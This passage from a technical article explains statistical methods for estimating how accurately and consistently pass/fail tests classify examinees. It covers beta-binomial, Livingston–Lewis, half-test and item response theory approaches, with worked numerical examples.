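Huynh's model is the case L = 0 and U = 1. Setting L above 0 makes sense on a multiple-choice test, where someone who guesses every answer will still get some right.

For errors they used an approximation that Frederic Lord published in 1965. When each question has its own probability of success, an examinee's total score follows a compound binomial distribution. Calculating it exactly requires the probability for every question. Lord's two-term approximation replaces all of that with a single number, k:

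Pr(X = x) = p_n(x) − k · π(1 − π) · [p_(n−2)(x) − 2p_(n−2)(x − 1) + p_(n−2)(x − 2)]

where p_n(x) is the binomial probability of x correct answers out of n. The correction leaves the examinee's average score alone and lowers the error variance from nπ(1 − π) to (n − 2k)π(1 − π). With k = 0 the errors are binomial.

The value of k comes from the reliability coefficient. If m is the mean score, V the observed variance and T the true-score variance (the reliability times V), then

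k = n · [(n − 1)T − nV + m(n − m)] / (2 · [m(n − m) − T])

Using KR-21 as the reliability makes k exactly 0, which suits a retest with newly drawn questions. KR-20 is normally higher than KR-21, so using it makes k positive, which suits a retest on a form with the same mix of difficulties.

Suppose the 20-item test with a mean of 10 and a KR-21 of 0.714 has a KR-20 of 0.75. Then k is about 1.19, and the error variance at each true score is 12% lower than under the binomial model. With a pass mark of 14, an examinee with a true proportion of 0.60 passes with probability 0.235 instead of 0.250, and gets the same result twice with probability 0.640 instead of 0.625.

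Lord's formula can produce small negative probabilities, which a valid probability distribution cannot have. According to Hanson, Lord considered these negative values negligible for ordinary tests unless the true proportion is below 0.01 or above 0.99.

### Fitting four parameters

Estimating the four unknowns requires four facts about the scores. Hanson's report documenting his computer programs uses the method of moments, which finds the beta distribution whose mean, variance, skewness (lopsidedness) and kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) match those the scores imply for the true proportions. Once k is known, the method has three steps.

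1. Remove the effect of error from the scores. When k = 0, the group's average of X(X − 1), divided by n(n − 1), estimates the average of π². The average of X(X − 1)(X − 2), divided by n(n − 1)(n − 2), estimates the average of π³, and the pattern continues for π⁴. A longer formula covers other values of k.
2. Turn these averages into the mean, variance, skewness S and kurtosis K of the true proportions, and calculate a + b = 6(K − S² − 1) / (6 + 3S² − 2K). A further formula splits the sum into a and b. If S is 0, they are equal.
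3. Calculate the limits, where SD is the standard deviation of the true proportions:

L = mean − a · SD · √[(a + b + 1) / ab]

U = mean + b · SD · √[(a + b + 1) / ab]

In the four-question example, the scores are equally likely, so X(X − 1) averages (0 + 0 + 2 + 6 + 12)/5 = 4, and dividing by 4 × 3 gives 1/3 as the average of π². The averages of π, π³ and π⁴ are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/5, and all four values match a flat distribution. The skewness is 0 and the kurtosis is 1.8, so a + b = 4.8/2.4 = 2 and a = b = 1. The standard deviation is 0.289 and the limits are 0.5 ± 0.289 × √3, or 0 and 1, so the method recovers the curve that produced the scores.

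With real data, the equations may have no solution, or may put L below 0 or U above 1. In that case Hanson matches only the mean, variance and skewness, and chooses L to bring the kurtosis as close as possible to its target. He reports that the best solution in practice almost always has L = 0 or U = 1.

Kurtosis is also hard to estimate. The true proportions have a kurtosis of 1 in the divided class and 1.8 under the flat curve, but the kurtosis of the scores is 1.67 in the first case and 1.70 in the second. With 1,000 examinees, chance differences in who takes the test typically change the score kurtosis by about 0.03, which is as large as the difference between the two cases. Estimating the two extra parameters on a short test therefore takes a very large group.

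After the fit, φ, κ and the error rates are calculated as in Huynh's model, with integrals from L to U. Hanson offered programs for this in 1991, and free software can now do these calculations. *An Implementation of the Hanson and Brennan Approach to Estimate Classification Consistency*, from the betafunctions package for the statistical language R, documents a function that takes the scores, the number of questions, the pass mark and a reliability coefficient.

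### What the 1990 comparison found

Hanson and Brennan compared three models: Huynh's, the four-parameter beta with binomial errors, and the four-parameter beta with Lord's compound binomial errors. Lee and colleagues, including Hanson and Brennan, later summarised the findings. The four-parameter models fitted the observed score distributions better than Huynh's. Switching from binomial to compound binomial errors made very little difference, so Lee and colleagues kept the simpler binomial errors in their own four-parameter model.

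Hanson and Brennan also recommended checking a model's fit before using its indices, by comparing the number of examinees who got each score with the number the model predicts. Fit matters because the model has to predict scores on a retest that never took place, and there is little reason to trust those predictions if it cannot reproduce the scores from the actual test.

The divided class might fail this check. Of 1,000 examinees, about 167 would score 2, whereas Huynh's model predicts 200. Chance typically produces a gap of about 13, so a gap of 33 would be suspicious. With 100 examinees, the numbers would be 17 and 20, a gap too small to notice. A bad fit is therefore a good reason to reject a model, but a good fit in a small group is only weak evidence for the model's false-pass and false-fail rates, because quite different true-score distributions can produce almost the same observed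 scores.

### An upper limit below the pass mark

In the four-parameter model, the fitted upper limit U can fall below the true pass mark, because U is estimated from the moments of the scores while the mark usually comes from a panel's judgement. When this happens, nobody in the model has a true score above the mark, so the false-fail rate is exactly zero and every pass is a false pass.

Suppose a 20-item test has a pass mark of 18, a true pass mark of 0.90 and a fitted upper limit of 0.88 on true scores. A test taker at that limit scores 18 or more with probability 0.56. The model can therefore predict a reasonable number of passes, and may fit the observed scores well, but all those passes would be false positives because no true score in the model reaches 0.90.

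Lee and colleagues met this problem at the highest cut scores of some ACT Work Keys tests. They suggest that it may not be critical, because the other models they fitted also put almost nobody that high. That is a fair defence of the overall accuracy, γ, but not of the false-fail rate, which may be small but is not zero if even a few people belong above the cut score. Huynh's two-parameter model avoids the problem because its limits are always 0 and 1. Lee and colleagues said they kept it in their comparison for this reason and because it is simple and often fits well enough.

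A programme that uses the four-parameter model should check the fitted limits before it publishes error rates. If U is below the true pass mark, reporting Huynh's version would be better, provided it fits acceptably.

### Peng and Subkoviak's normal approximation

In 1980, Peng and Subkoviak proposed a shortcut for Huynh's calculation that needs only the mean, the standard deviation, the reliability and the pass mark. They assumed that scores on two sittings follow a bivariate normal distribution, a pair of bell curves whose correlation equals the test's reliability. The only preparation is to express the pass mark in standard deviations from the mean:

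z = (pass mark − 0.5 − mean) / standard deviation

Subtracting 0.5 puts the boundary halfway between the highest failing score and the lowest passing one. If Z₁ and Z₂ are the standardised scores on the two sittings, then

φ = Pr(Z₁ and Z₂ are both at or above z) + Pr(Z₁ and Z₂ are both below z)

Printed tables or standard software give these probabilities. When the boundary is exactly at the mean, so that z = 0, there is an even simpler formula:

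φ = 0.5 + arcsin(reliability) / 180°

A reliability of 0.90 gives 0.5 + 64.2/180, or 0.86. So if the boundary is at the group's mean, about one examinee in seven would get a different result on a retest, even with excellent reliability.

For the 20-item test with a mean of 10 and a reliability of 0.714, the standard deviation is 3.94. The approximation can be set beside the exact beta-binomial values from Brennan and Lee:

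| Pass mark | φ, exact | φ, normal | κ, exact | κ, normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 0.775 | 0.771 | 0.514 | 0.499 |
| 15 | 0.867 | 0.876 | 0.444 | 0.439 |
| 18 | 0.966 | 0.963 | 0.277 | 0.336 |

The error in φ is under one percentage point at all three pass marks. At a pass mark of 18, where few people pass, the normal curve has slightly too many people in its upper tail, and κ is noticeably too high. Even for the four-question test, whose distribution is flat rather than bell-shaped, the approximation gives a φ of 0.75, compared with the exact value of 0.771.

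Peng and Subkoviak did not address accuracy. Lee and Harris describe how later researchers added it by assuming that true and observed scores also follow a bivariate normal distribution. The correlation between them is the square root of the reliability, and the true pass mark is standardised with the standard deviation of the true scores, which is smaller than that of the observed scores. This gives γ and both error rates from the same few figures. Unlike the four-parameter beta, a normal distribution has no upper limit, so some examinees always count as truly above the mark.

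The approximation still needs a reliability coefficient. Peng and Subkoviak used KR-21, in line with Huynh. In 1989, Woodruff and Sawyer proposed splitting the test into two parallel halves, correlating their scores, and scaling the correlation to the full test length with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), where r is the correlation between the halves. Lee and Harris think the choice of coefficient may make little practical difference, but, like Brennan and Lee, they favour KR-21 and coefficients of the same kind.

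The normal approximation doesn't use data on individual questions, so it also works for essays and weighted totals if a suitable reliability coefficient is available. Wan and colleagues found it relatively accurate in simulations of tests that mix right/wrong and graded questions, and noted that its simplicity could save testing programmes considerable resources. Huynh's and Hanson and Brennan's models, by contrast, require every question to be right or wrong and to carry equal weight. Livingston and Lewis removed that restriction in 1995 by replacing the real test with an imaginary one made up of right/wrong questions. They called the number of questions in the imaginary test the effective test length.

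## The Livingston–Lewis method for weighted and graded scores

Many exam scores are not simple counts of right answers. A licensing exam might have 60 multiple-choice questions worth one point each and two essays marked from 0 to 20, for a total out of 100. A harsh marker can take five points off an essay, the same loss as five wrong multiple-choice answers. Some programmes also weight their sections unequally, or report scores on a scale such as 200 to 800, where a point does not correspond to a question. Livingston (1984), in *Estimating the Reliability of Classifications Based on Composite Scores*, pointed out that much of the published work assumed a known number of equally weighted questions and so did not apply to such scores.

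Samuel Livingston and Charles Lewis set out their method in a 1993 research report for the Educational Testing Service (ETS), *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Composite Scores*, and then in a 1995 journal article, *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Test Scores*. The method takes the examinees' total scores, the lowest and highest possible scores, the pass mark and a reliability coefficient. It doesn't require answers to individual questions.

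### Effective test length

The effective test length, ñ, is the number of right/wrong questions that would give scores as reliable as the real ones. These imaginary questions are equally difficult, and an examinee's answers to them are independent once the true score is fixed. The formula is

ñ = [(μ − min)(max − μ) − r · σ²] / [σ² · (1 − r)]

where

- μ is the group's mean score
- σ² is the variance of the observed scores
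- min and max are the lowest and highest possible scores
- r is the reliability coefficient.

Suppose the exam above has a mean of 60, a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.85. Then σ² is 225, and

ñ = (60 × 40 − 0.85 × 225) / (225 × 0.15) = 2,208.75 / 33.75 = 65.4

which rounds to 65 imaginary questions, or pseudo-items.

The formula comes from equating two expressions for the average error variance and solving for ñ. By the definition of reliability, the average error variance is σ²(1 − r), or 33.75 here. On a test of ñ right/wrong questions rescaled to the same minimum and maximum, an examinee with true score T has an error variance of (T − min)(max − T)/ñ. The group average of this expression is the formula's numerator divided by ñ.

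Treating the 100 points as 100 questions would make the exam look more precise than it is. The average error variance would be 22.1, and the typical error would be 4.7 points instead of 5.8.

A linear change of scale does not affect ñ. If the programme multiplies every score by 6 and adds 200, the mean becomes 560, the standard deviation 90 and the limits 200 and 800, but ñ is still 65.4. A non-linear conversion generally changes ñ.

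For an ordinary test of n equally weighted right/wrong questions, the effective length ñ is exactly n if KR-21 is used as the reliability, and usually longer if KR-20 is used. The earlier 20-item test, with a mean of 10 and a KR-20 of 0.75, has an effective length of 22.7. As a share of the scale, the error variance is 12% smaller on a test of that length than on one of 20 questions. Lord's k gave the same 12% reduction for this test, so the two corrections give the same average size of error.

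### From the pseudo-items to the two tables

The rest of the calculation follows Hanson and Brennan's model closely:

1. Convert each score X to the new scale: X′ = ñ · (X − min) / (max − min). A score of 72 on the example exam becomes 46.8 out of 65.
2. Fit a four-parameter beta distribution to the true proportions, using the converted scores.
3. For each true proportion π, use the binomial model with ñ questions to find the chance of passing.
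4. Average over the fitted curve to get the accuracy table and the consistency table. For consistency, the results of two sittings are independent given the true score.
5. Adjust the tables so that the predicted pass rate equals the actual one.

Put the pass mark of the example exam at 60, which is exactly 39 of the 65 pseudo-items. The fitted curve depends on the shape of the scores. Assume here that its limits come out at 0 and 1. A mean of 0.60 and a true-score variance of 0.85 × 225 / 100² = 0.0191 then give a = 6.93 and b = 4.62. An examinee with a true score of 55 passes with probability 0.25, and averaging such probabilities over the curve gives this table:

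| | Observed: fail | Observed: pass | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **True score below 60** | 0.412 | 0.072 | 0.484 |
| **True score 60 or above** | 0.053 | 0.463 | 0.516 |
| **Total** | 0.465 | 0.535 | 1.000 |

So γ is 0.875, and about 13% of all passes are false. If the group took the test twice, 8.6% would pass and then fail, and the same share would fail and then pass, so φ is 0.827 and κ is about 0.65.

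Step 5 matters when the model's predicted pass rate differs from the observed one. For example, if the model predicts a pass rate of 53.5% but 57% of the group actually passed, multiplying the pass column by 0.570/0.535 and the fail column by 0.430/0.465 makes the column totals match the observed rates. The false-pass rate then rises to 0.077, the false-fail rate falls to 0.049, and γ hardly changes.

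Rounding is one common reason for a mismatch. A pass mark of 65 converts to 42.25 pseudo-items, so the imaginary examinee needs 43, equivalent to 66.2 points on the real exam. With an effective length of 10, the gap between neighbouring scores would be 10 points, and the shift could be much larger.

The adjustment uses group totals and does not depend on which examinees passed. Wan and colleagues applied the method to American bar examination data with and without the adjustment and got almost the same estimates of φ and κ either way.

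### Choosing the limits of the scale

The lowest possible score is not always obvious. Markers may never give an essay zero, and people who guess on multiple-choice questions rarely get them all wrong. If the programme enters 20 as the minimum for the example exam instead of 0, the effective length drops from 65 to 42.

Livingston and Lewis found that the choice of limits affects the effective length and the standard error at each true score, but has little effect on accuracy and consistency. In the example, changing the minimum moves error from one part of the scale to another but leaves the average error variance at 33.75. The standard error falls from 5.7 points to 4.1 at a true score of 30, but at the pass mark of 60, where most of the wrong decisions happen, it only rises from 6.1 to 6.2.

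Under the binomial model, standard errors also shrink towards both ends of the scale, whichever limits the programme picks. With a minimum of 0, somebody with a true score of 95 has a standard error of only 2.7 points. This is reasonable for right/wrong questions, since a person who knows nearly everything has little room to vary, but less obviously right for essays, because two markers can disagree about an excellent essay as much as about an average one. For an exam with a very high pass mark, it would be worth checking the model's standard error near that mark against scores from a second marker before publishing error rates.

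### How close the estimates come

In Livingston and Lewis's evaluation, the estimated percentages of examinees correctly and consistently classified were within one percentage point of the actual values in most cases. This good result is stronger evidence for the method's estimates of consistency than for its estimates of accuracy, because two sets of real scores can supply an actual value for consistency (φ) but not for accuracy (γ). Any check of accuracy has to use simulated true scores or some substitute for them.

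*Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications in a Standards-Referenced Assessment* (Young and Yoon, 1998) describes an early application of the method to the New Standards Reference Examinations in mathematics and English, which American pupils in grades 4, 8 and 10 took in spring 1996. These examinations reported proficiency categories and included work other than multiple-choice questions. For total scores, the estimated accuracy of classifying pupils as having met the standard ranged from 85% to 98% across grades and subjects, and the estimated consistency ranged from 77% to 96%.

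If the ends of the two ranges belong to the same examinations, those with 2% wrong classifications have 4% changed results, and those with 15% have 23%. Changed results are more common than wrong classifications at both ends, as expected, but both sets of figures come from the same fitted model, so this pattern is not evidence that either set is right. The ranges are wide enough that a single figure for the whole programme would have misled schools at one end or the other.

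### An error in the reliability coefficient

The reliability coefficient enters the calculation twice. It determines the variance of true scores, r · σ², and the effective test length, which sets the size of the errors. If the coefficient is too high, the model spreads true scores too far from the pass mark and underestimates the errors, and both make the decisions look more accurate and consistent than they are.

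The normal approximation from the previous section gives a quick idea of the effect. For the example exam, with the pass/fail boundary exactly at the mean, the figures are:

| Reliability supplied | Effective length | γ | φ | κ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 49 | 0.852 | 0.795 | 0.590 |
| 0.85 | 65 | 0.873 | 0.823 | 0.647 |
| 0.90 | 98 | 0.898 | 0.856 | 0.713 |

Changing the coefficient by 0.05 moves φ by about three percentage points, which is more than the typical error in Livingston and Lewis's evaluation, and moves κ by about six points.

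Checking the model's fit won't reveal that the reliability coefficient is wrong. Whatever coefficient the programme supplies, the true-score and error variances add up to the observed variance, and the beta distribution is fitted to the rest of the observed shape as closely as possible. In Wan and colleagues' bar examination data, the mean, variance and skewness of the fitted scores matched the observed values perfectly, as the method is designed to ensure, but a model with the wrong reliability could match them too.

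The same data show that this happens in practice. Wan and colleagues converted the total scores and the pass mark to a new scale with a normal shape. Apart from a few cases in the tails, each raw score had its own converted score, so the same people would pass and φ should have stayed the same. But the estimated reliability fell from 0.866 to 0.850 in one jurisdiction and from 0.853 to 0.834 in the other, and the Livingston–Lewis estimates changed with it. Lee's compound multinomial model, which uses the individual question scores, gave nearly the same estimates on both scales.

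The choice of reliability coefficient also determines what counts as a replication. A coefficient based on how well the questions agree with each other reflects luck in the choice of questions. But if one marker reads both of a candidate's essays, that marker's severity raises or lowers both marks together, so it is counted as part of the true score. A correlation between marks from different markers would count severity as error but leave out the choice of essay topics. A programme that wants φ to cover new questions and new markers needs a coefficient that covers both, because the Livingston–Lewis method cannot add a missing source of error.

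### The method in current software

Version 2.0.0 of the R package *betafunctions* (Haakstad, 2026), released in October, has functions for this method as well as for Hanson and Brennan's and Lee's. The user supplies the scores, the reliability, the pass mark and the two limits of the scale, and the package returns both tables with their indices.

The package departs from the original method in several ways. The largest, according to R Documentation's *An Implementation of the Livingston and Lewis (1995) Approach to Estimate Classification*, which describes version 1.9.0, is that the package calculates consistency with Hanson's 1991 method, while the original used a split-half approach. This may overstate the difference, because Livingston and Lewis describe estimating agreement between two alternate forms by assuming that scores on them are independent given the true score, which is also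 the basis of Hanson's calculation. Wan and colleagues also describe the original as calculating consistency in Hanson and Brennan's way.

The package also reports accuracy figures that the original made possible but did not include, such as the share of passes that are correct. In the example, that share is 0.463/0.535, or 87%. A licensing board may find this more useful than γ because it shows what share of licence holders should have failed.

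When the four-parameter fit gives impossible values, such as an upper limit above 1, the package switches by default to a two-parameter beta that matches only the mean and variance. Hanson's programs also tried to match the skewness. The user can set the limits of the two-parameter curve, for instance to 0.25 and 1 for questions with four options, where a guesser gets a quarter right. An upper limit below the true pass mark does not trigger the switch, because it is a possible value, so the user has to check for it.

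Two smaller differences can also change the published figures. The source file *R/classification.R*, from before version 2.0.0, has no step that matches the predicted pass rate to the observed one. The older versions also rounded fractions inconsistently. With 65 pseudo-items, a pass mark of 64 converts to 41.6. The package rounded this to 42 for the accuracy table but down to 41 for the consistency table, so the two tables gave pass rates about four percentage points apart for the same exam. Version 2.0.0 rounds up in both. Anyone comparing this year's indices with older ones from the package should recalculate the old ones first.

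The package overview, *Two- And Four-Parameter Beta Distributions and Classification Accuracy and Consistency*, demonstrates the method with coefficient alpha as the reliability. For right/wrong questions, alpha equals KR-20, which Brennan and Lee advise against for pass/fail decisions. Users who copy the example will tend to slightly overestimate accuracy and consistency if new forms of their test can vary in difficulty. For mixed exams, Wan and colleagues instead used a coefficient that, like KR-21, counts the luck of drawing easy or hard questions as error.

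### Half-test methods

Programmes without a suitable reliability coefficient can get information about error by splitting the test in two and comparing the halves. This works for many kinds of score because it requires only a score on each half.

Woodruff and Sawyer (1989), in *Estimating measures of pass-fail reliability from parallel half-tests*, derived two such methods, both of which use the Spearman–Brown formula to project from half a test to a whole one. The first assumes only that the halves are parallel. The second, mentioned earlier as a way to supply the correlation for the normal approximation, also assumes that scores are normally distributed. In their simulations, the second method did slightly better when scores were close to normal, but the first did better when scores were moderately or severely skewed, or symmetric but flatter than a bell curve. Scores are often skewed on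 licensing exams that most candidates pass, so the first method seems the better choice there.

Breyer and Lewis (1994), in *Pass-Fail Reliability for Tests With Cut Scores*, start from pass/fail results on the halves. Each half gets its own pass mark, and the two must add up to the pass mark for the whole test. For a total of 60 they might be 30 and 30, or 32 and 28 if one half is easier. The calculation then has four steps:

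1. Count how many examinees pass both halves, fail both, or pass only one.
2. Find the tetrachoric correlation, which is the correlation that a pair of bell curves would need in order to produce those counts.
3. Use the Spearman–Brown formula to project it to the full test.
4. Use the result as the correlation between two sittings of the full test, again assuming a bivariate normal distribution, and calculate φ.

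Suppose half the group passes each half-test and 76% get the same result on both. Applied in reverse, the arcsine formula for a boundary at the mean gives a correlation between the half-tests of sin(0.26 × 180°) = 0.729. The Spearman–Brown formula raises this to 2 × 0.729 / 1.729 = 0.843, and the arcsine formula then gives a φ of 0.819 for the full test. Breyer and Lewis supply look-up tables for the calculation and show how to apply it to right/wrong questions, graded performance tasks and mixtures of the two.

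The method assumes a bell-shaped distribution and comparable halves, and the second assumption is hard to meet. Wan and colleagues could split the multiple-choice part of the bar examination by session, because it has parallel morning and afternoon sessions of 100 questions each. The essays had no natural split, so the researchers divided them at random three times and averaged the results. They warn that different splits give different estimates, and they suspect that the method overestimates φ. The method also handles only one pass mark, and it cannot handle scale scores unless the programme has a conversion for each half.

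An unlucky split causes the same sort of error here as a wrong reliability coefficient does in the Livingston–Lewis method. Both halves also come from one sitting, so φ doesn't reflect day-to-day changes in the examinees. An exam of one long essay can't be split, but the Livingston–Lewis method can still use a reliability coefficient from a separate study in which some candidates wrote a second essay.

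## Item response theory methods of Rudner, Guo and Lee

The Livingston–Lewis and half-test methods use only scores on the whole test or on large parts of it, so they do not account for which questions an examinee got right. They also do not suit computer-adaptive tests, which choose each question based on the examinee's previous answers. Item response theory (IRT) models the answer to each question separately. Three IRT methods are in common use: Lawrence Rudner's from 2001, Fanmin Guo's from 2006 and Won-Chan Lee's from 2008. Rudner's and Guo's methods apply to pass marks on an ability scale, and Lee's applies to pass marks on the total score.

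### Ability, difficulty and information

IRT puts examinees and questions on the same scale. An examinee's position on it is their ability, θ, and programmes usually set the scale so that θ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the group. In the three-parameter model, the probability of a correct answer is

P(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where

- b is the question's difficulty, its position on the θ scale
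- a is its discrimination, which sets how steeply the probability rises around b
- c is the probability that somebody with very low ability gets it right, for instance by guessing.

The two-parameter model sets c to 0, and the one-parameter model also gives every question the same a. Some programmes multiply a by 1.7, which only changes its units.

Take a test of three questions with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, where a = 1 and c = 0 for all three. An examinee with a θ of 0 gets them right with probabilities 0.731, 0.500 and 0.269. The model assumes that the answers are independent once θ is fixed, so the probability of a set of answers is a product. If someone gets the first two right and the third wrong, that product is

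L(θ) = P₁(θ) · P₂(θ) · [1 − P₃(θ)]

This is the likelihood. The maximum-likelihood estimate of θ is the value that makes it largest, which here is 0.80.

The precision of the estimate depends on the test information. When c = 0, it is

I(θ) = Σ a² · P(θ) · [1 − P(θ)]

and the standard error of the estimate is 1/√I(θ). At 0.80 the three questions provide information of 0.121 + 0.214 + 0.248 = 0.583, so the standard error is 1.31, larger than the spread of the whole group. To get it down to 0.3, the test needs information of 11.1. That takes about 44 questions with a = 1, or 11 with a = 2, all pitched exactly at the examinee's level. A programme can therefore make the error small where it matters most by choosing questions whose difficulty is close to the pass mark.

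### Rudner's normal curves

Rudner (2001), in *Computing the Expected Proportions of Misclassified Examinees*, assumed that estimates of θ scatter around the true value in a normal curve whose standard deviation is the standard error. His formula starts from the true θ. Guo (2006), in *Expected Classification Accuracy using the Latent Distribution*, gives a version that starts from the examinees' estimates and is easier to apply:

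1. Put the pass mark on the θ scale.
2. Draw a normal curve around each examinee's estimate, with the standard error as its standard deviation.
3. Measure the area on each side of the pass mark.
4. Add up these areas separately for examinees who passed and examinees who failed, and divide by the number of examinees. The four results form the accuracy table.

Suppose the pass mark is 0 and an examinee has an estimate of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.3. The mark is 0.2/0.3 = 0.67 standard errors below the estimate, so the area above it is 0.75. The probability of the same result on two sittings is then 0.75² + 0.25², or about 0.62. Here are the figures for that examinee and three others with the same standard error:

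| Estimate of θ | Result | Area below 0 | Area above 0 | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | Fail | 0.952 | 0.048 | 0.909 |
| −0.1 | Fail | 0.631 | 0.369 | 0.534 |
| 0.2 | Pass | 0.252 | 0.748 | 0.623 |
| 0.8 | Pass | 0.004 | 0.996 | 0.992 |

Averaging the areas on the same side as the result gives a γ of 0.83, and averaging the last column gives a φ of 0.76. Rudner and Guo covered only accuracy. Yakut and Önen (2025) state in *Comparison of Classification Accuracy and Consistency Indices Under the Item Response Theory* that Wyse and Hao added the consistency formula in 2012.

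The false-pass and false-fail rates, unlike γ, depend on what each examinee's curve is taken to show. For the two examinees who failed, the areas above the mark come to 0.104 of the group. In Guo's version the curve shows where an examinee's true θ may be, so 0.104 is the false-fail rate, the expected proportion of the group who failed but should have passed. In Rudner's original formula the curve shows the estimates that a person with a known θ might get. The R package irtQ follows Rudner's reading even when it uses examinees' estimates in place of true values, so it counts the same 0.104 as false passes by people whose true θ is below the mark. A programme that publishes the two error rates separately has to check which reading its software uses.

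### Rudner's two examples

For his 2001 example, Rudner generated 50 questions at random, with an average a of 1.43 and an average c of 0.20, and assumed that the group's abilities were normally distributed. He set the pass mark at −0.25, so about 60% of the group had true abilities above it. He then tried two changes. One added ten highly discriminating questions with difficulties exactly at the pass mark, and the other lowered the mark examinees had to reach without changing the true mark.

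| Version | Correct results | False passes | False fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 questions | 88.5% | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Ten questions added | 91.7% | 4.8% | 3.6% |
| Mark lowered to −0.40 | 87.5% | 9.8% | 2.7% |

In the original version, the test fails 8.5% of the examinees who should pass and passes 15.8% of those who should fail. Rudner gives the test's reliability as 0.92, but his average standard error of 0.393 implies a reliability of about 0.87 in a group whose true θ has a standard deviation of 1. The 0.92 looks like a correlation between true and estimated θ, which is the square root of reliability.

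Adding 20% more questions removed more than a quarter of the errors, because all the new questions were informative at the pass mark. Rudner considers it misguided to lower the mark to allow for measurement error, since error is as likely to raise a score as to lower it. That is a good argument if false passes and false fails are equally bad, but the lower mark can be the better choice if false fails are worse. It produces 3.3 percentage points more false passes and 2.3 points fewer false fails, which is worthwhile if a false fail is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a false pass.

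Rudner also estimated the effect of retakes, but he did so by cubing a group average, which is wrong here. He cubed the average failure rate of those who should pass, 0.085³ = 0.0006, and concluded that hardly any of them would fail three times. The same method gives those who should fail a 1 − 0.842³ = 0.40 chance of passing at least once in three attempts. (Rudner's paper has 0.428, an arithmetic slip.) People who should pass but fail once are mostly just above the mark, so they are much more likely than average to fail again. If ability is spread evenly near the mark and the standard error is constant there, about 0.9% of those who should pass would fail all three times, about fifteen times Rudner's figure, and about 35% of those who should fail would pass at least once.

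In *Expected Classification Accuracy*, Rudner (2005) extended the method to questions with partial credit. This changes only the information formula, because the rest of the calculation uses just the estimates and their standard errors. He applied it to a Maryland reading test that sorted eighth-graders into five levels with only ten questions, and calculated an expected accuracy of 81.4%. A shortcut that interpolates linearly between the standard errors that test contractors report at the cut scores gave 78.0%.

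Nearly one pupil in five was placed at the wrong level, and the testing agency did not report individual results. Rudner found the test good enough for reporting on groups, since the errors from placing pupils too high and too low almost cancelled out. The predicted share of pupils at each level was within half a percentage point of the true share.

Halving the standard errors would raise the accuracy to 91%, and quartering them would raise it to 95%. With questions of similar quality, information grows in proportion to the number of questions, and the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the information. Halving the standard errors would therefore take a test of about 40 questions, and quartering them would take about 160.

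### Guo's use of the likelihood

The likelihood is often asymmetrical, unlike a normal curve. Guo shows a likelihood from a 35-question test that peaks at an ability of 0.33 and falls much more slowly below that point than above it. Guessing can produce this shape, because a correct answer is weaker evidence against low ability if a weak examinee could have guessed it.

Guo's method therefore drops the normal curve and uses the likelihood itself. It takes these steps:

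1. Choose a lowest and a highest possible θ, and mark off closely spaced points between them.
2. Calculate the likelihood of the examinee's answers at every point.
3. Divide each value by their total, so that they add up to 1.
4. Add up the values on each side of the pass mark, and build the accuracy table from them as in Rudner's method.

For the examinee who got two of the three questions right, 0.734 of the area under the likelihood between −3 and 3 lies above the pass mark of 0. For Rudner's curve, centered at 0.80 with a standard error of 1.31, the proportion is 0.730. The two results are close even though the test is so short.

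The difference is larger for examinees with perfect scores. If all three answers are right, the likelihood keeps rising as θ rises, so there is no maximum-likelihood estimate to put a curve around. Guo's method still gives a probability of 0.962 that the examinee is above the mark, but this depends on the chosen limits. Extending them to −4 and 4 raises the probability to 0.977.

Using the likelihood alone also assumes that every θ between the limits is equally plausible before the test. If θ in the group follows a standard normal distribution, high values are less common than this assumption implies. Weighting the likelihood by that distribution lowers the figure for the examinee with two right answers from 0.734 to 0.65. The difference is small on a long test because the answers have much more influence than the starting assumption.

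Guo compared his likelihood method with Rudner's on a state test with 32 questions and three levels, taken by about 6,100 students. The estimated accuracy was 0.870 with the likelihood method and 0.858 with Rudner's normal curves. Guo notes that the test was fairly reliable and that the gap might be wider on a less reliable one. He considers the likelihood method better founded and Rudner's easier, since it takes a few lines of code. Both methods require good estimates of each question's parameters a, b and c, and Guo's uses them at every point on the scale.

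### Lee's method for total scores

Many programmes use IRT to build and check their tests but still decide who passes by adding up points. Lee (2008), in *Classification Consistency and Accuracy for Complex Assessments Using Item Response Theory*, set out a general method for such tests, which he published as a journal article in 2010. It needs the probability of every possible total score at a given θ. Listing all the ways to reach each total would take far too long on a real test, so Lee uses a recursive calculation that Lord and Wingersky published in 1984. It adds one question at a time:

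new Pr(x) = old Pr(x) · (1 − P) + old Pr(x − 1) · P

Here P is the probability of getting the added question right. An examinee with x points after that question either had x points before it and got it wrong, or had x − 1 and got it right.

At a θ of 0.80, the probabilities of success on the three questions are 0.859, 0.691 and 0.451. The calculation goes as follows:

| Questions included | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
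| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.141 | 0.859 | | |
| First and second | 0.044 | 0.363 | 0.593 | |
| All three | 0.024 | 0.219 | 0.489 | 0.267 |

For example, the probability of 2 points on the whole test is 0.593 × 0.549 + 0.363 × 0.451 = 0.489. For a question with partial credit, the formula has one term for each possible mark, so the method also works for tests that mix multiple choice with graded answers.

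The pass mark in points is the sum of the success probabilities at the θ pass mark. At a θ of 0, this sum is 0.731 + 0.500 + 0.269 = 1.5, so an examinee needs 2 points to pass. The examinee with a θ of 0.80 passes with probability 0.489 + 0.267 = 0.757 and gets the same result twice with probability 0.632. The examinee's expected total is 2.0, above the true mark of 1.5, so a pass is the correct result and the accuracy is also 0.757.

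All three questions have the same discrimination, so the estimate of θ depends only on the total, and 2 points always gives an estimate above 0. The exact chance that a new estimate would be above the mark is therefore also 0.757. Rudner's 0.730 is a normal approximation to it.

Using the same whole number for the observed and the true pass mark creates a half-point gap. In a 20-question example from irtQ, where the top level starts at 14 points, an examinee with an expected total of 13.5 counts as truly below the top level but has a 0.505 probability of reaching it. On short tests, setting the true mark half a point lower avoids counting such results as errors.

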